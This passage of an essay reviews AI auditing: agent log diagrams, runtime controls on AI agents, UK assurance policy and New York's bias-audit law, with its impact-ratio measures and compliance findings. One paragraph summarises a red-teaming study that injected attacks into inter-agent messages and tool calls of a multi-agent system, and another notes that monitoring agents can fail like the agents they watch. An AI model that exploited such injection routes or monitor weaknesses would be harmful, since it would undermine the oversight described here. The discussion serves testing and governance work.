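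With agents, the first difficulty is finding out what they did. Wu, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentGraph* that developers now have to read long logs by hand, that risk officers cannot audit how agents reach decisions and that regulators cannot verify compliance. Their software turns the logs into a diagram of agents, tasks, tools, data and people, with each item linked to the log lines that support it. It also checks for five kinds of failure, such as bad planning and invented facts, and can rerun a prompt with only a person's race or gender changed.

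The links let a reviewer check what is in the diagram. They help less with finding what is missing, because a language model extracts the diagram and could leave out an important step. Wu and colleagues report no error rates in their three-page demonstration paper. Holistic AI has nevertheless built the research into its product, according to its *What is an Agent Graph?*.

A companion paper, *AgentSeer* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2026), makes a stronger case for changing how firms test. The researchers built a system of six agents that analyses an online shop's sales. Testers usually put an attack in the user's question, but the researchers put one in every step, including messages between agents and calls to tools. They found weaknesses that testing the model alone does not reveal. The demonstration used one set of agents and one model, so it can't show how common such weaknesses are.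 But the practical advice is sound: a firm that buys a tested model and builds an agent on it needs to test the agent as well.

Holistic AI turns a client's policies into automatic controls on AI agents because, according to its *What is Runtime Enforcement?*, documents, reviews and after-the-fact audits are too slow for software that acts in milliseconds. The company's *Runtime Agentic Enforcement* presents this as a move "from observation to enforcement", with the focus shifting from what an agent says to what it does. The controls can block an action, pause it or redirect the agent to an approved tool. Nashawaty (2026), in *AI governance shifts toward provable control*, reports that other firms are looking for similar capabilities, including verifiable evidence of what their agents do.

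Koshiyama had touched on this idea in the 2024 paper, which lists "circuit-breaking" among its fixes for deployed systems but doesn't explain how that would work. The emphasis has since changed, and the company now uses the slowness of audits as a selling point.

According to *Governing AI Agents* (2025), AI agents that monitor other agents can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor, and their failures could do wider damage if people have come to rely on them. A fixed rule, such as one that forbids an agent to delete customer records, avoids some of these risks.

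Run-time controls suit actions that are wrong in themselves, like that deletion or a payment to the wrong account, but they are much weaker against bias. Each of the supermarket's 65 rejected women might have received a defensible score, in which case a control that checked them one at a time would have blocked none of them. The gap appears only when someone compares all the women with all the men, as a bias audit does.

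## What does Koshiyama make of UK assurance policy and laws that require audits?

Koshiyama and co-authors broadly support the British plan to grow a market for AI assurance, and they favour the New York and EU laws that require some audits. Their criticisms are mostly about method. They think accounting is an imperfect model for checking AI, and they showed that one of New York's measures of bias can fail to detect it. But the bigger problem in New York has been that few employers publish an audit, and outsiders can't tell which of the rest were required to.

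### The UK roadmap and the 2022 commentary

The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) published its roadmap because buyers of AI had little reliable information about whether a system followed the rules. It wanted a market of independent assurers to supply that information, much as accountants and cybersecurity testers do in their fields. The UK's national accreditation body and the British Computer Society might together accredit the people who do this assurance. The CDEI also warned of "ethics washing", in which a firm has its AI audited selectively to improve its reputation.

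Barrance and colleagues, including Koshiyama, objected to the comparison of AI assurance with accounting and cybersecurity, which are narrower, mature industries with established rules and certificates. Technical standards take a long time to write, so new technology may overtake them.

Firms already sell assurance without a recognised certificate. The commentary calls this "implicit accreditation", meaning the assurer in effect takes on the risk if the system fails. Barrance and colleagues wanted assurers and developers to share that risk for now. Their proposal is reasonable, but most of them worked for an assurer that would benefit from it.

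They also doubted that companies would voluntarily open their live systems to researchers. HireVue, for example, which sells video interview software, published an explanation of its AI only after a privacy group had complained to a US regulator. They thought the law would have to require openness unless the industry's culture changed.

This caution is in some tension with the July 2024 post, in which Koshiyama and colleagues again compared algorithm audits to financial audits. The two texts are compatible if they meant the comparison only as a forecast that audits will become compulsory, not as a claim that accountants' methods will work for AI.

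There is some historical support for that forecast. Mökander (2023) recounts in *Auditing of AI* that an 1844 Act of Parliament required British company directors to give investors audited accounts, and that the first professional bodies for accountants formed shortly afterwards. The legal requirement therefore came before the profession had matured. But Mökander warns that the analogy "only goes so far" and that an audit is no stronger than the institutions behind it.

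The UK government has since moved slowly towards building those institutions. The CDEI became the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in 2024. In September 2025, nearly four years after the first roadmap, the UK's science and technology department published a new roadmap for third-party assurance. It included plans for a voluntary code of ethics, an £11 million innovation fund and a framework setting out the skills assurers need.

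When audits are voluntary, the client can also choose what they cover. In a case study on the UK government's website, Holistic AI describes "bespoke" audits in which clients decide whether to examine one kind of risk or several. A firm could have its hiring tool checked for privacy but not bias, which is close to the selective auditing that the CDEI warned about.

### New York City's bias audit

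Employers don't have that choice under Local Law 144, because its yearly audit must cover bias. They must also give candidates certain notices, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor reports each group's impact ratio, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest group selection rate. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75. The auditor also reports ratios for racial groups and for combinations such as Black women.

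A ratio of 0.75 is below the four-fifths mark of 0.8, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The employer can publish the figure and keep using the tool. Other discrimination laws still apply, so a rejected woman could use the published figure as evidence in a lawsuit.

An unlawful process can also produce a good ratio. Suppose the employer adds five points to every woman's score, and ten more women pass. The tool now selects 40 men and 40 women, and the ratio is 1. But that adjustment breaks the Civil Rights Act of 1991, and an auditor who sees only the final selections would not notice it. This argument comes from Chatterjee, Hilliard and Gulley (2023), in *The argument for holistic AI audits*, not from Koshiyama.

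### The trouble with the median

Many hiring tools give each candidate a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. The city first proposed that auditors of these tools compare the groups' average scores. Under the revised rule, auditors now compare the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023), which has Koshiyama as last author, argues that neither measure reliably detects bias.

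One of their examples has two groups with the same average score of 50. In one version, the standard deviation is 2 points in group A and 18 in group B, so nearly everyone in A scores close to 50 while B's scores vary widely. Half of each group scores above the median, so the ratio is 1. But if the groups are the same size and the employer takes only the top 10% of candidates, the cut-off is about 65, and around 20% of group B and almost nobody in group A get through.

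The team then examined real scores for 77,460 candidates from ten models built by a recruitment company. The company passed everyone who scored at least 50. The team tested each model once for sex and once for ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In three of these, the company's cut-off produced a ratio below 0.8 for at least one group, but using the median as the cut-off did not. In a fourth, only the median produced a ratio below 0.8.

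The paper proposes two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the other gives the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. Here are the results for the three cases that the median missed, with the authors' suggested limit of 0.8 for every column:

| Model and group | Ratio at median | Ratio at company's cut-off | Average ratio | Share of cut-offs at 0.8 or above |
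|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, Black candidates | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Model 3, two or more ethnicities | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Model 5, two or more ethnicities | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.66 |

The city's measure narrowly misses the bias in the first case and clearly misses it in the other two. The proposed average does little better, since it misses the same two. The share of cut-offs detects bias in all three, though the authors note that it flags bias more often than the other measures. They recommend using several measures, and accept that an auditor who knows the employer's cut-off should test the tool at that cut-off. New York could adopt that last suggestion without new mathematics.

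### Process audits in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties on matters such as transparency and risk assessment. Chatterjee, Hilliard and Gulley argue that the auditor may approve a well-run procedure for removing illegal content without finding out how much remains, which is the opposite of the weakness in New York's law. They want auditors to examine both process and results.

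In the 2024 paper, Koshiyama and colleagues place the Digital Services Act at level 1 of their scale of access (documents only) and Local Law 144 at level 4 (decisions and true outcomes).

Both placements are doubtful. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act entitles auditors to "all relevant data and premises", which is far more than a checklist. The paper's own table puts bias in outcomes at level 3, because an impact ratio only needs the tool's decisions. Filippi and colleagues calculated their ratios from scores and demographic data, without access to the models. The mistake probably comes from the word "outcome", which can mean a tool's decision or what happened later.

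Koshiyama and colleagues also argue that putting audits into law stops people without technical knowledge from deciding how much access an auditor gets. New York's law doesn't prevent this. According to Cen and Alur's *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the law's rules leave the auditor or a standards body to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

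### Have the rules spread?

In 2022, Barrance and colleagues worried that American states and cities would write AI rules that confused firms or contradicted each other. They expected New York's law to have effects beyond the city, because employers would choose to audit tools they used elsewhere. They also thought the EU AI Act might become a global standard, as EU data protection law had.

The worry about conflicting rules was sound. State rules on AI at work now differ widely:

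- **Illinois** has banned discriminatory uses of AI in employment since January 2026 and requires employers to tell workers when they use it.
- **California** has had rules since October 2025 that make an employer's testing for bias relevant to its defence in court, but they don't require an audit. Its legislature also passed a bill in 2026 to stop employers from using AI alone to fire or discipline workers, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*.
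- **Connecticut** has required employers since October 2026 to disclose whether AI contributed to certain mass layoffs, Mills also reports.
- **Colorado** passed a law on high-risk AI in 2024 and postponed it in 2025, before it had applied to anyone.

Business groups now make the same complaint. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) told New York's city council on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that another package of local AI bills could add to "regulatory confusion".

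The forecast that New York's approach would spread has been less accurate. None of the four states' measures above copies its requirement for an annual published audit. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) found that AI laws around the country were still few and narrow. One employer told researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city, the reverse of what Barrance and colleagues expected. It is too early to judge the forecast about the EU because most of the AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply.

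### How many employers comply?

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for audits in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two supermarkets could therefore use the same software and only one of them need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and of the 26 that replied to the researchers, 23 said it did not. Outsiders can therefore count the employers that comply but not those that don't, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null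 compliance".

The published results also looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market score below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Withholding an audit may be rational, because the city's fines could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case could cost far more.

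By November 2024, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues had found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies (*Auditing the Audits*, 2025). In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. One audit can contain dozens of ratios, so this is less of a contradiction than it seems.

They also found that 83% of audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose 20 more people had applied in the earlier example without giving their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 30 out of 120 and the ratio about 0.63. If it selected them all, the ratio would be about 1.04. Neither extreme is likely, but the missing data make the reported 0.75 much less certain than it looks.

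Some audits were even less informative about real hiring. An employer may rely on data pooled from other employers, and one audit used randomly generated applicant scores.

The city did little to check any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while state auditors found at least 17 at the same companies, according to the trade article *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*. The city had received only two complaints in two years, but applicants who don't know a tool is being used can't complain about it.

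Enforcement may improve. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, a post for an audit firm, that the city accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. In *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), WilmerHale told employers in November to expect a more aggressive department, with more money and staff under a new commissioner.

This record weakens the case for Local Law 144 more than the case for compulsory audits. Without the law, there would probably be far fewer public audits to study. But requiring audits achieves little if employers decide whether they are covered and nobody checks. A better law could require every large employer to file a statement with the city, even if it says it uses no such tool. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central public collection of audits and a ban on overwriting old ones.

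### Can the firm that sells the remedy do the audit?

An auditor that also sells remedies has reason to be lenient with a client, because it wants the client to hire it again and may end up judging its own remedies. Holistic AI sells both services. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes the company's governance platform as including "a mitigation function", while Holistic AI advertises New York bias audits that are "fully independent and impartial". Gerchick and colleagues found that Holistic AI was one of the two most common auditors under New York's bias audit law, each with 20% of the reports.

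The conflict arises when one client buys both services, and the 2024 paper comes close to recommending this. Koshiyama and colleagues assume that the auditor will recommend fixes and that another audit will follow once the client has made them. They don't say that a different firm should do the second audit. US law is stricter about financial auditing. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, it has barred auditors of listed companies from selling those clients many other services, including the design of their financial information systems.

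One of Holistic AI's own audits shows why outside checks matter. Wright and colleagues report that the firm's audit of Lendlease, a property company, gave no impact ratios for race or ethnicity. The omission doesn't prove that a commercial interest affected the audit, but a regulator should have asked about it.

Supporters of compulsory audits have three replies. The first is that independence rules can limit conflicts of interest. New York already bars people from auditing a tool if they helped to develop, distribute or use it, or if they have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. This excludes the most obvious conflicts, but it doesn't expressly stop an auditor from selling the employer other software. New York could close that gap by copying the rule for financial auditors.

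The second is accreditation, in which an outside body could test auditors' competence, review a sample of their work and remove those who approve everything. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' demographic data were missing, and they found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. But an accrediting body needs an agreed standard to judge auditors against, and Barrance and colleagues were right that this would take time.

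Koshiyama's own answer is to tie each audit to a named law. In the July 2024 post, Koshiyama and colleagues write that a general audit would probably not satisfy either New York's law or the EU's. Tying an audit to a law makes it harder for an auditor to choose a flattering test or for a client to claim too much, but it works only as well as the law does. An honest, accredited auditor of the hiring tool with the altered scores would still report a ratio of 1 if the auditor did only what Local Law 144 requires.

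An auditor can check more than the named law requires while still auditing against it. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) sets out criteria for New York audits that combine the impact ratios with checks on governance and risk assessment. An auditor who asked how the employer produced its final scores would have a good chance of discovering the extra five points.
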